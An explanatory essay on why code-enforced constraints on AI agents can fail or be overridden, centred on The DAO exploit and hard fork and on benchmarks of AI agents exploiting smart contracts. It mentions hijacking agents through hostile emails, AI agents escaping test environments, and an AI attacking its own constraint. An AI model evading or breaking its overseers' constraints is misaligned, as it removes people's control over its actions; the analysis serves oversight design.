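# Why constraints on AI that are enforced only by code tend to fail or be overridden

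## What it means for code to enforce a constraint

A code-enforced constraint is a limit or protection that software applies without a person deciding each case. A vending machine, for example, hands over a drink once the coins are in, whatever the customer's reasons. De Filippi and Hassan (2018), in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, list other early cases, including phones locked to one network, cars with built-in speed limits and copy protection on films. Since about 2016, people have also used programs to hold and pay out large sums of money on ledgers that no single company keeps. Several researchers now want to apply the technique to artificial intelligence, either to restrict what an AI system can do or to guarantee it something, without relying on a court, a regulator or a trusted person. When code has controlled money, its constraints have sometimes held, but at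 other times the code produced a result that people could not accept, and they changed the result.

### Three ways to cap an agent's spending

Suppose a family lets an AI agent (a language model that can make bookings and payments as well as write) arrange a holiday, and does not want it to spend more than 2,000 euros.

The family can write the limit into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts. The model reads the limit along with everything else it reads on the job, and a hostile email or web page can steer it away from the limit. The model can also make an arithmetic mistake. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi write in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) that text alone cannot make an agent comply.

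The family can instead sign a contract requiring the company that operates the agent to repay anything the agent spends above 2,000 euros. Overspending then costs the company money, but the family has to notice it, complain and perhaps sue to get the money back. De Filippi and Hassan see this as the general difference between law, which courts and police enforce after a breach, and code, which blocks the breach beforehand.

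The remaining option is a gate, a program outside the AI that checks each requested action and runs it only if the rules allow it. Only the gate holds the card details. If the agent has already committed 1,200 euros and asks to book a hotel for 900, the gate adds the two, finds that 2,100 is over the limit, and refuses. It refuses whether the agent has been hijacked or is merely confused, because the total is the same either way. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system of this type called AgentBound, which enforces rules at the boundary where the running system acts and does not rely on training the model to behave.

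Only the gate is code-enforced. It covers only what passes through it, so an agent with access to a second card could bypass it. Whoever runs the gate can also edit the number, so if a travel agency runs it, the family must again trust the agency. Blockchains are the best-known attempt to remove the need for that trust.

### An escrow on a blockchain

A buyer wants to pay for a machine only after it arrives, and the seller wants to ship it only once the money is safe. Traditionally a bank or a notary holds the money in escrow, but a program can hold it instead.

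A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. They add entries in batches, called blocks, and link each block mathematically to the one before. As a result, nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed, at least "under ideal operation" (NIST, the US standards institute, 2026). In the escrow, the ledger records that the buyer's deposit exists and where it is.

*Validators* run the computers that agree on the next block (older networks call them miners). On Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, they put up their own capital as collateral. The buyer's deposit counts as made once the validators accept a block that contains it.

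A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to its rules. The escrow contract needs two rules: pay the seller when delivery is confirmed, and return the money if thirty days pass without confirmation. By default, nobody can delete such a program or reverse its payments, according to *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website. The program runs only when someone sends a transaction that triggers it, so on day thirty-one the buyer must still request the refund.

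The program cannot detect the machine's arrival by itself. Ethereum's designers deliberately shut out outside data, because relying on it could disrupt the agreement among the computers that run the program. The program therefore needs an *oracle*, a source that supplies it with facts about the outside world. Here the oracle might be the courier's delivery record, and if that record is wrong, the contract pays the wrong party even though its code runs exactly as written. *Oracles*, another guide on the same site, gives the example of a bet on a US presidential election, which a contract can settle only after an outside source has reported the winner.

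An *admin key* is a credential that lets its holder pause or change a deployed program. The escrow's developer may keep one to repair mistakes, but could also use it to redirect the deposit. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined the 500 Ethereum contracts with the largest ether balances. It found that an attacker could take over at least 70 of them, holding about 2.5 million ether, through such privileged accounts. Developers can spread this power among several people by requiring, say, four of seven keyholders to sign.

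People can also change the rules of the blockchain that the contract runs on. A *soft fork* is a change that older software still accepts, typically because it only tightens the rules. For example, validators could freeze the deposit by agreeing to ignore every transaction that touches the escrow. A *hard fork* is a change that older software rejects, and it could return the deposit to the buyer. Yaga, Mell and colleagues explain in *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2018) that anyone who declines to update stays on the old ledger. The network can then split, with the seller paid on one side and unpaid on the other. A *rollback* discards recent entries, so the transactions they recorded no longer count.

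Even a very short smart contract can surprise its users. The Ethereum guide gives a complete example, a vending machine that sells cupcakes for one ether each from a stock of 100, which only the owner's account can refill. The program has no instruction for withdrawing ether, so every payment would stay in it permanently. This is harmless in a teaching example, but NIST warns that a small bug in a working contract can lock funds or let a stranger move them, often irreversibly.

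### Szabo's case for contracts that software secures

The computer scientist Nick Szabo defined the smart contract in 1994, well before blockchains, and made the case for it at length in 1997. Ordinary enforcement is weak online, he argued, because nobody can arrest or imprison anyone over a network, the parties may live under different legal systems, and a court's award of damages is hard to collect across borders. He proposed building the terms of a deal into hardware and software so that breaking them costs more than it brings in. A vending machine's lockbox, for example, can be breakable as long as breaking it costs more than the coins inside are worth.

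Szabo gave the example of a car bought on credit. A digital lock that admits only the owner stops thieves, but it also stops the lender from repossessing the car. So the designer adds a back door for the lender, then makes it open only after a set period of missed payments, then makes the final payment close it permanently. The lock then enforces the terms of the loan. Szabo noted that it would still need exceptions, because the lender's software should not disable a car moving at 75 miles an hour.

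Szabo claimed less for the idea than some later enthusiasts did. Software can secure only terms that can be stated completely as an algorithm, and most contract disputes concern an event that the parties did not foresee or did not write down. Working out every eventuality in advance is expensive and may be impossible. Cryptography still requires some trust, because a coded message stays secret only as long as the people with the key keep it secret. A program can also carry out terms that its user never sees, which Szabo called "smart fine print". Once one person has written software to strip copy protection from a file, everybody else can use that software at almost no cost. Szabo still saw a role for human adjudicators, and excluded from the analysis attackers, such as armies, who will spend heavily just to do damage.

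The economic standard works poorly when the stakes are high. A vending machine is safe partly because it holds little money. An attacker has much more reason to put effort into breaking a limit meant to contain a very capable AI, or a contract holding a fortune on an AI's behalf.

### Two meanings of "code is law"

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000) that code regulates behaviour on the internet because it sets the terms on which people can do anything there. A website for adults could accept a certificate that proves only age, or require one that also discloses name, address and profession. Both enforce the same age rule, but the choice between them determines how much privacy visitors have. "The code is not fixed", Lessig writes. People write it, and Lessig argues that the public ought to have a say in what they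 write.

The later meaning of "code is law" is a demand that whatever a smart contract does must stand. This demand grew firmer in 2016, when most of Ethereum's users adopted a hard fork to undo a theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. A minority kept the old ledger going and named it Ethereum Classic. The declaration of independence of Ethereum Classic (2016) lists "code is law" among its principles and forbids reversing the ledger's history for any reason, but permits technical upgrades.

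*Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* (Arvicco, 2016) argues that results on the ledger are final and that courts deal with thieves in the ordinary way. It compares this to gravity: a piano pushed out of a window falls, and whoever pushed it still has to answer to a judge. The paper also makes a serious argument for finality, which is that a community that reverses one theft has to explain why it leaves the others alone, and it has no statute, judge or appeal procedure on which to base that explanation.

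But the demand has its own difficulty, which Myers sets out in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*. The blockchain is itself software. If whatever code produces is right, then whatever changed blockchain software produces is also right, so the slogan gives no basis for deciding which version should rule. People settle that by choosing which version to run. The technology lawyer Preston Byrne objects to both uses of the phrase. His *In DeFi, code is not law* (2023) describes the power of those who run websites as private discretion exercised under the law, and smart contracts as subject to the courts, which take them into account.

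Lessig's observation is true of the family's gate, since the gate controls what the agent can buy. The 2016 demand also requires people not to change the gate when they dislike the outcome, and the program alone cannot ensure that.

### Limits on an AI and protections for one

The 2,000-euro cap is a *limit*, which restricts what an AI may do. A *protection* restricts what people may do to an AI or requires them to do something for it. For example, a program might pay out money that a developer has promised to an AI system, or prevent anyone from deleting the system's stored parameters.

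The same mechanism can enforce both limits and protections, but the effect of an override, in which people set aside or change the result the code produces, differs between them. The likely opponent of a limit is the AI or someone who has hijacked it, so an owner's power to override the code can be a useful safeguard, though the owner may also use it to lift the limit. With a protection, the people who can override the code are often the ones it was supposed to bind.

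### Who proposes this for AI, and why

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) is an early and broad proposal for constraining AI that exceeds human abilities in every area. Carlson went through published lists of the ways such a system could become dangerous, asked what would block each one, and arrived at eleven "axioms". They include licences for access to the technology, an identity code for every critical component, an audit trail, ethical rules stored on a distributed ledger (such as a blockchain) so that nobody can alter or delete them, and smart contracts through which each generation of AI would bind the next. The moral rule is that no one may use force or fraud, so every voluntary exchange counts as moral.

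Carlson's main reason is speed. A hostile AI might arise within a fraction of a second, too fast for people to react, so the response has to be automatic. Carlson also wants rules that resist tampering, and distrusts any central authority that someone could corrupt or capture.

Carlson acknowledges that the paper has no solution for some cases in which a malicious person already has the means to do harm, and no guaranteed solution for machines that replace people at work. The rule of voluntary exchange may not help against an AI persuasive enough to get consent to anything. A more basic problem is that a ledger can preserve the wording of a rule but can't make an AI act on it. Carlson assigns that job to a "behavior control structure" with the values at its roots, and concedes that this structure may need significant development. Without a gate between the AI and its actions, an unalterable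 rule works only as a prompt, which the AI may not follow.

More recent proposals mostly concern agents that trade with one another, where the main attraction of enforcement by code is that neither party has to trust the other. A company cannot inspect its supplier's agent, but both can read a contract's code. *AgentCity* (2026) uses smart contracts, rather than instructions in prompts, as executable law for agents with different owners. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) attributes the appeal to the difficulty of altering a recorded entry, which would require subverting most of the network, and to rules that run without an intermediary. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest smart contracts that encode the limits of an agent's task, with an AI judge as the oracle. They treat this as one layer among many because they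 expect no single measure to be enough.

The law also leaves a gap, because an AI agent has no legal status and cannot open a bank account or enter a binding agreement without a person or company to sponsor it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) starts from this fact in proposing a blockchain as the agents' financial system. But the people and companies behind an agent may still be liable for what it does, so some designs keep a role for the law. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) puts a "legal wrapper" around contracts between agents, so that a party can go to court over a breach that the code cannot capture. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), one step reaches a verdict on what the contract requires and a separate enforcement system applies it, so contracts do not execute themselves.

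### Six questions for any such proposal

The order matters, because each question stays open even when the earlier ones have good answers. The family's gate serves as the example.

1. Does the code do what its specification requires? A *specification* is the exact statement of what a program must do or prevent. A gate that checks two simultaneous payments separately may let both through and break the cap.
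2. Does the specification capture what people meant? If it caps each payment at 2,000 euros and not the total, a flawless program will permit ten payments of 1,900.
3. Are the inputs true? The gate adds up the prices it receives, and a hotel may leave out a fee.
4. Who can change the code or set aside its result? The candidates include the holder of an admin key, the validators and the company that owns the server.
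5. Can someone copy the AI without the constraint? Anyone can download, run and alter an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose trained parameters are public, and the new copy need not go through the gate.
6. What can the law compel? A court may order the operator to repay the money, hand over a key or switch the system off, whatever the program was written to do.

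## The DAO: a full case from bug to fork

In the spring of 2016, more than 11,000 people put about 150 million dollars into The DAO, a smart contract on Ethereum that worked as an investment fund. In June, somebody used a bug in the contract to take almost a third of the money. In July, within twelve weeks of the launch, most of the network's miners switched to software that returned the money.

### A fund without managers

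The German startup Slock.it wanted to build locks that people could open by paying over a blockchain. The company first planned to fund them by selling tokens, according to *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* (2016) by its co-founder Christoph Jentzsch. Later versions of the plan gave buyers a vote on how Slock.it spent the money, and then full control over it. In the final version, Slock.it was only one of many companies that could apply to the fund. The code was public, several people launched copies, and the community picked one at random, which became The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization".

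For 28 days from 30 April, anyone could send ether, Ethereum's currency, to the program and receive tokens in return, initially 100 per ether. After that, anyone who put down a deposit could propose a project. Token holders would vote in proportion to their tokens, and the program would pay out the money. A dozen volunteer curators, including Ethereum's creator Vitalik Buterin, would vet the proposals. In *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, a history of the project, Quinn DuPont reports that the program had about 900 lines of code and raised just under 12 million ether, or 14 percent of all the ether in existence. DuPont values this at 250 million dollars and Jentzsch at 150 million. The figures probably differ because the price of ether rose steeply before the attack.

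A holder who wanted to leave had to "split". The program then set up a new fund with the same code, called a *child DAO*, and moved the holder's share into it. The share had to stay there for several weeks.

The fund's website explained all this in ordinary language, but the explanation was not binding. Larry Wall (2016) quotes the terms in *Notes from the Vault*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta commentary: neither the explanation nor any other document could add "any additional obligations or guarantees beyond those set forth in The DAO's code". If the website and the code differed, the code took precedence. The front page promised that the fund would run on "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", according to an archived copy quoted in *The DAO*, David Gerard's very critical account.

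### The warnings

On 26 May, while the fund was still collecting money, three researchers, including Vlad Zamfir, who was one of the curators, asked the curators to suspend it. They had found ways in which the voting rules could work against the voters, which they described in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016). The token holders could have imposed a pause themselves by voting down every proposal, but the three advised against relying on that because the flaws they had found were in the voting.

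The attacker used a different flaw, which came to light in early June. On 9 June the developer Peter Vessenes warned in a blog post that an attacker could probably empty almost any contract that tracked users' balances. According to DuPont, a smaller project called MakerDAO had confirmed that the attack worked and alerted The DAO's developers. Slock.it's Stephan Tual announced on 12 June that no DAO funds were at risk. The developers and others had searched the code for the flaw and found nothing. Promoters also cited a security company's review, but Techdirt noted in *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) that the only report they linked to was three pages long.

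According to Phil Daian's *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (2016), the developers had already corrected the same programming pattern in a planned update. But they could not install it until the token holders had reviewed it for two weeks and voted for it, a rule that also prevented the developers from tampering with the fund. Slock.it announced the update on 13 June, and the attack began four days later, on 17 June.

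### How the bug worked

When a holder asked to split, the program did four things in this order:

1. It worked out the holder's share of the fund from the holder's token balance.
2. It moved that amount of ether into the child DAO.
3. It paid the holder any reward due from earlier investments.
4. It set the holder's token balance to zero.

The problem was in the third step, the reward payment. On Ethereum the recipient of a payment can itself be a program, which runs when the payment arrives. When the attacker's program received the reward, it requested the same split again. The fourth step had not yet happened, so the balance was still intact. The fund calculated the same share, moved it a second time and paid the reward again, which set off a third request. Programmers call this a *re-entrancy* or *recursive call* bug, because the outside program re-enters a function that has not finished.

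Take an invented fund that holds 10,000 ether and has issued 10,000 tokens. A holder of 100 tokens wants to leave. The share due is the holder's tokens, times the ether in the fund, divided by all the tokens:

100 × 10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 ether

The holder's program nests the request so that the split runs twenty times before any run reaches its last step. Each run moves 100 ether, because the totals in the formula come from a record stored with the split proposal, which stays the same for every call. Twenty runs therefore move 2,000 ether. As the runs finish, each sets the holder's balance to zero, though only the first changes it. The program has recorded the departure of one holder with 100 tokens. The others still own 9,900 tokens, but only 8,000 ether is left to back them.

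Setting the balance to zero before making any payment would have stopped the attack, because the second request would then have moved nothing.

DuPont counts 3,689,577 ether taken in the real attack, about 30 percent of the fund. Other counts are about 3.6 million of 11.5 million, nearly the same share. The loss was between 50 and 60 million dollars at that week's prices. The price of ether fell from over 21 dollars to about 13 on the news, as David Z. Morris reported in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (2016), so ether holders who had never invested in The DAO also lost money. Ethereum itself worked correctly, as its computers ran the contract exactly as written and agreed on every result.

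On the day of the attack, Emin Gün Sirer, one of the three who had asked for the moratorium, questioned in *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) whether the flaw was a bug at all. Calling behaviour a bug requires a specification of what was wanted, and The DAO had none apart from its code, which had hardly any comments. On that view, the attacker had only read the terms more carefully than the developers. But the developers had already changed the pattern in their planned update, which they would hardly have done if they had meant holders to collect their share twenty times. Their intention was clear enough, though nobody had written it down in a form that a reviewer could check the program against.

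### A delay, a rescue and a failed freeze

A Reddit user noticed the money leaving and raised the alarm. Within hours Ethereum's main developers gathered in a private chat, where they asked the large exchanges to stop trading ether so the attacker could not sell any. Some exchanges refused because they feared a panic and damage to their reputation, but the major ones eventually agreed.

The attacker could not have sold much anyway, because the stolen ether was in a child DAO, where the waiting period applied as it did to everybody else. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, put the remaining wait at about 27 days (many accounts say 28). The attacker had got around the fund's bookkeeping but could not get around this delay, which the code still enforced, and everything people did afterwards depended on the time it gave them.

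The same delay trapped the honest investors. Anyone who split off to escape ended up in a child DAO with the same bug, where the attacker could follow. A group of volunteers used the attacker's own method to move the rest of the fund, then worth around 100 million dollars, into a child DAO they controlled, planning to return the money later. The program handled this rescue just as it had handled the theft, because the two differed only in what the volunteers meant to do with the money, and investors had to take their word for that.

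The volunteers' money was also stuck behind a waiting period, and the attacker still had the rest. Buterin had proposed a soft fork on the first day. Miners would treat as invalid any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children, so the ether would stay where it was. He promised "NO ROLLBACK". A week later, *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) put the choice to the community on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, and noted that many people wanted an immediate hard fork, whose implications nobody yet fully understood. The soft fork would take effect on 30 June if the miners voted for it.

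The plan collapsed two days before that date, when Hess, Keefer and Sirer (2016) showed in *Ethereum's DAO Wars Soft Fork is a Potential DoS Vector* that the freeze would let anyone paralyse the network almost for free. Ethereum normally charges the sender for every step of computation, even when the transaction fails, which makes it expensive to flood the network with useless work. A miner who enforced the freeze would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and if it did, discard it without collecting a fee. An attacker could send a program that performed a million pointless calculations and then called The DAO at the end. By offering a very high fee that nobody would ever collect, the attacker could also make miners pick this program first. Miners would spend their time on worthless work and produce mostly empty blocks.

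Miners could not solve the problem by reading each program before running it, because the sender can disguise the fund's address and no general method can predict what every possible program will do without running it. On 28 June, Felix Lange's *Security Alert* (2016) for the Ethereum Foundation confirmed the weakness, rated it severe and advised miners to vote down the soft fork until somebody found a better solution. Nobody found one, and the freeze never took effect.

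A follow-up post, *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016), drew the wider conclusion that the same attack threatens any majority of miners that tries to exclude transactions because of what those transactions do when run. This counts in favour of enforcement by code, since a majority had wanted to override a contract and the network's design made one way of doing so too risky. But the protection is narrower than the post's title suggests. A miner can read the sender's address without running anything, so a ban on particular senders is less vulnerable to the attack. The majority also still had another way to override the contract.

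### The vote and the hard fork

Hess, Keefer and Sirer had listed the remaining choices. If nobody changed anything, the investors would lose between 30 and 100 percent of their money. Miners could go ahead with the soft fork and put up with the attacks for a while. Or they could adopt a hard fork, which the three considered technically the cleanest and most secure option, though they left its ethics aside.

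The Ethereum Foundation, which maintained the most important software, did not want to appear to decide this alone. In *To fork or not to fork*, Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) wrote on 15 July that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and that "no decision is the right one". The developers used the website Carbonvote, which weighted votes by how much ether each voter held. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Peter Todd had asked for such a vote and complained of pressure on opponents, citing a public message from Slock.it's account asking for the identity of anyone organising against a fork.

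The vote only set the default option in Geth, one of the programs that miners and other operators ran, and each of them could still choose the other option. It also left little time for debate, since the fork was due within a week of Wilcke's post. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* says that ether holders passed the proposal with 85 percent of the vote. That may be a mix-up, because 85 percent is also the share of miners who followed the fork, according to Buterin's announcement that day.

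The hard fork took effect on 20 July, at block 1,920,000. The new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' child DAOs into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange every 100 tokens for one ether. When Buterin announced the result in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), investors had already collected about 4.5 million ether.

The fork removed no entries from the ledger, though many accounts call it a rollback. Casey Detrio (2017) calls it an "irregular state change" in *EIP-779*, the technical record of the fork. At one block, the software moved the balances of a list of accounts without any instruction from their owners. The rules for running programs stayed the same. The ledger's history still includes the attack and all the payments that other people made during the five weeks after it.

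The waiting period kept the stolen ether in a known account, so the fork could take it without affecting anyone else. If the attacker had sold it in June, the developers would have had to take it from the buyers or discard five weeks of everyone's transactions.

On Ethereum Classic, the old ledger that a minority kept running, the attacker still had the ether.

### The argument over reversal

The day after the attack, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer said they had studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and used it. They said any fork would be a "seizure of my legitimate and rightful ether". Gerard thinks the letter was probably a hoax, but many people who had not taken anything made the same argument. One Reddit user wrote that Ethereum had worked exactly as intended.

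The terms gave the argument some force, because investors had agreed that nothing outside the code could add to their rights, and the code allowed the transfer. The law firm Porter Wright later pointed out in *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity* that acting within a contract's express terms is normally called performance. Calling it theft requires some agreement outside the code that the transfer violated. Sirer also argued that if the attacker had lost money to The DAO by mistake, the developers would have kept it and said that this was how programmed money worked.

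Opponents of the fork also worried about its effect on every other contract. Ethereum advertised itself as a platform on which programs run "without any possibility of downtime, censorship, fraud or third party interference". If a majority could reverse a contract's result, Sirer asked, how was a smart contract any better than one on paper? Others thought the platform would stay trustworthy only if badly written contracts were allowed to fail.

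Alex Van de Sande, an Ethereum Foundation designer who had taken part in the rescue, objected for a different reason. He told IBTimes in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin* that the question was less about The DAO than about who had the power to make such decisions, and that a hard fork would set a bad precedent. *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) reports the complaint that influential people who lobbied for the fork had invested in The DAO themselves. Several leading figures at the foundation had also served as The DAO's curators.

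Supporters of the fork considered this theft. The investors had joined a fund, and none of them had agreed that whoever read the code most cleverly could take the money. Legal systems look at what people intended, and a line on a website does not cancel that. Buterin discussed the question of intent in an essay the same month. One Reddit user replied to the purists that "we don't live in this idealistic cryptoanarchy world yet".

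Supporters of the fork also pointed to the size of the loss. The DAO held one seventh of all ether, Ethereum was about a year old, and the investors were among its earliest and most enthusiastic users. Wall records the concern that letting the attack stand would discourage people from investing again. This practical argument is weak as a principle because it offers nothing to the victim of a small theft. Arvicco's objection about the thefts that a community leaves alone applies fully here. The supporters could have answered that this theft was unusually easy to undo because the money had not moved. That is a fair reason for treating it differently, but it depends on luck and on a waiting period that nobody designed for that purpose.

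The remaining argument was that the community had a right to choose its own software. Nobody can force a miner to run a particular program. The miners had signed nothing with The DAO's investors or the attacker, and anyone who disagreed could stay on the old ledger, as some did. This argument answers the letter's claim about broken terms fairly well, because the clause about The DAO's code governed what the fund owed its members and could not oblige thousands of outsiders to keep using the same version of Ethereum. The argument does not answer the charge that Ethereum had advertised freedom from interference, and a user who relied on that advertisement in May had reason to feel misled in July.

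Wall saw something more ordinary in the whole dispute. Commercial contracts leave gaps, for the reasons that Szabo had given, and the parties renegotiate when something unexpected happens. That is also what happened here. Somebody who claimed to speak for the attacker offered to return part of the money in exchange for keeping the rest, and the other side refused. The decision then fell to the community, many of whose members had a financial interest in the outcome. Wall points out that parties to large contracts usually try to avoid this by naming a court with no stake in the case. The DAO's designers had left out courts and renegotiation, so when the code failed people had to improvise a procedure in five weeks. (In 2017 the US securities regulator concluded that the law had applied to the fund all along.)

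### What carries over to AI

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, lists the attack as Incident 50. The entry alleges that The DAO "developed and deployed an AI system", though a note on the same page says it is unclear whether any AI was involved. No AI was involved, since The DAO was a short program with fixed rules and a person attacked it. The case therefore provides no evidence about how an AI would behave under a constraint enforced by code, or how hard it would look for a way out.

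It does provide evidence about the constraint. Curators, outside reviewers and thousands of investors with money at stake could all read these 900 lines, and the bug survived even after a public warning about that type of bug. The family's gate would have the same kind of fault if it approved each payment before updating the running total. An agent could then break the cap by accident, by repeating a request that seemed to have failed.

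The case also complicates Carlson's argument that only automatic enforcement is fast enough. The DAO's attacker acted faster than people could respond, and the repair took 33 days. The money was saved because a rule made everyone wait and people used that time to act. A designer could copy this with a gate that holds large or unusual actions for some time before carrying them out. But the delay worked because ether cannot leave the ledger that records it. If an AI has sent out a confidential file or copied its own parameters to another computer, a majority of miners cannot reverse that.

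The override also happened under conditions that may not recur. The loss was huge, the network was young, its leading developers knew one another, and most of the miners were willing to follow them. A single case cannot show how often people will override code, but it does show that they can, even against the terms, the advertising and the objections of a loud minority. That offers some reassurance to an owner who has put a faulty limit on an AI, but not to an AI whose money a smart contract protects. In 2016 the majority stepped in for investors who included some of the network's most influential people, and the same procedure could have emptied any other account on the ledger.

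## Checking that the code does what it says

An early survey of Ethereum suggests that the DAO's bug was not just bad luck. Researchers led by Loi Luu collected 19,366 smart contracts from the ledger on 5 May 2016, six weeks before the attack. They ran them through Oyente, a tool they had built to trace the paths a program can take and look for known kinds of mistake. It flagged 8,833 contracts, or 46 percent, according to The Morning Paper's summary of the research, *Making smart contracts smarter*.

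The most common mistake, in 5,411 contracts, was ignoring the failure of a call to another program. Such a contract might transfer ownership of something even though the payment for it had failed. In 3,056 contracts, the result could depend on the order of transactions, which miners control. Eighty-three relied on the time recorded in a block, which a miner could shift by about 15 minutes. The re-entrancy bug was in 340 contracts, including The DAO.

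Oyente flagged patterns that an attacker might be able to use, and the contracts containing them held only about 30 million dollars in total. The 46 percent is therefore a better measure of how carelessly people programmed in 2016 than of how many contracts a thief could have emptied.

Careful checks do not always help either. Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* examines a 31-line token contract by Peter Borah that repeatedly checks that it holds at least as much ether as its records show. An earlier version required the two figures to match exactly, but anyone could have disabled it by sending a tiny unrecorded payment. Changing "exactly" to "at least" fixed this but created a new vulnerability. An attacker could re-enter the contract halfway through a withdrawal to create an unrecorded surplus, which the check allowed, and then take the surplus out. The check and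 the repair were both sensible, but together they made even this short program unsafe. Borah wrote the contract to demonstrate bad practice, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

### What AI agents can find

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench, a test based on 405 contracts that were exploited in the real world between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent received the source code, a private copy of the blockchain, ordinary programming tools and one hour. It passed if it increased its balance of the network's currency by at least 0.1 units. All the money was simulated. The researchers left out thefts that depended on stolen keys or on deceiving people, so the test covers only flaws in code.

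With eight attempts per contract, ten models together broke 207 of the 405, for 550 million dollars in simulated money. The original attacks are public and a model might have read about them in training, so the researchers separately counted the contracts that people had attacked after the models' training data ended. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) together broke 19 of these, or 56 percent, compared with 2 percent for AI agents a year earlier. The 19 were worth up to 4.6 million dollars, but two of them accounted for 92 percent of that, so the total is a poor guide to the typical contract.

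Every contract in SCONE-bench had a flaw that somebody had already exploited. Someone about to deploy a new constraint would learn more from the same team's other experiment, which tested models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Two of the models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 to an attacker. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker independently exploited one of the two flaws and took about $1,000.

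Two contracts in 2,849 is less than a tenth of one percent, compared with Oyente's 46 percent. Oyente counted suspicious patterns, whereas the experiment counted only flaws that a 2025 model could exploit for money in a single run, so neither figure is the chance that a given constraint has an exploitable bug. For a new constraint, that chance depends on how complicated it is, how thoroughly people have checked it and how much an attacker stands to gain.

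According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), smart contracts routinely secure more than 100 billion dollars. Many of these programs have survived constant attempts to steal the money they hold, which is better evidence that their code works than any review, but it isn't conclusive. In November 2025, an attacker took more than 120 million dollars from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, because the program rounded numbers in the wrong direction. A new limit on an AI would start without any record of surviving attacks.

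EVMbench is a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built from about 120 serious flaws found in 40 professional audits. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best model for each task exploited 72 percent of the flaws, repaired 41.5 percent and detected 45.6 percent. A month later, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that the detection results were unstable and that a different model performed best at exploitation. It also pointed out that real attackers face unfamiliar code without hints about where the flaw is.

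*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 541 real incidents on nine blockchains. The best scores were lower, at 37.5 percent for detection, 43.7 percent for exploitation and 23.4 percent for repair. Even so, the top agent made $57.4 million in simulated profit over 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. A repair counted only if it stopped the original attack and still let legitimate transactions through, which partly explains why repair scored lowest. These results are from June 2026 and probably understate what an attacker can do today, because newer models have come out since.

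Developers can run the same agents on their own code before they release it. But if nobody can change the program after release, developers can fix only the flaws they find before then, while attackers can keep searching with every new model.

Flaws in code are a particular problem when the code is supposed to constrain an AI, because the AI may be better at finding them than the people who wrote the code. AI agents have already escaped from test environments built to contain them. The benchmarks measure only ability, because the researchers instructed the agents to attack. They don't show whether an AI would attack its own constraint without being told to, but a person who hijacks an agent can tell it to.

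### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Testing cannot rule out bugs, because nobody can try every possible input. A mathematical proof can cover every input. In *formal verification*, programmers describe precisely what a program does and what it should do, then prove that the first always satisfies the second. In October 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues published the strongest recent case for code-enforced constraints on AI, a framework that applies proof to each action an agent takes.

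In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which the family cannot inspect, to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The agent may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission, or be misled by a fraudulent email. It works inside the *Airlock*, a gate whose software is open to inspection. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros.

The contract contains *clauses*, conditions that must be true at every instant. Spending, including fees, stays at or below 2,000 euros. The passport goes only to the consulate. Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The contract's goal is three confirmed nights and a visa. When the agent proves it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family, so the family can't withhold it. If the visa is refused or thirty days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

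Each action the agent can request comes with a *tool model*, a description of everything that might happen while the action runs. The model for a hotel booking has to allow for the hotel charging any amount up to the stated maximum, refusing the booking or not replying. It must also cover outside events, such as a price change or a new email. The model can include outcomes that never occur, but it must not leave out any that could.

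From the clauses and the tool model, the Airlock works out an *obligation*, the statement that the agent must prove before the action runs. Write *s* for the state of affairs before the action and *s′* for any state during or after it. C(*s*) means that every clause is true in *s*, and D(*s*, *s′*) means that, according to the tool model, the action can lead from *s* to *s′*. The agent must then prove two things for every *s* that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see:

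- there is at least one *s′* for which D(*s*, *s′*) is true;
- for every *s′* for which D(*s*, *s′*) is true, C(*s′*) is true as well.

The first condition prevents the agent from getting permission for an action that nobody has analysed. Without it, if the model contained no outcome for some unusual request, the claim that every outcome is safe would be true only because there were no outcomes. The second condition means that the clauses remain in place whatever the action does.

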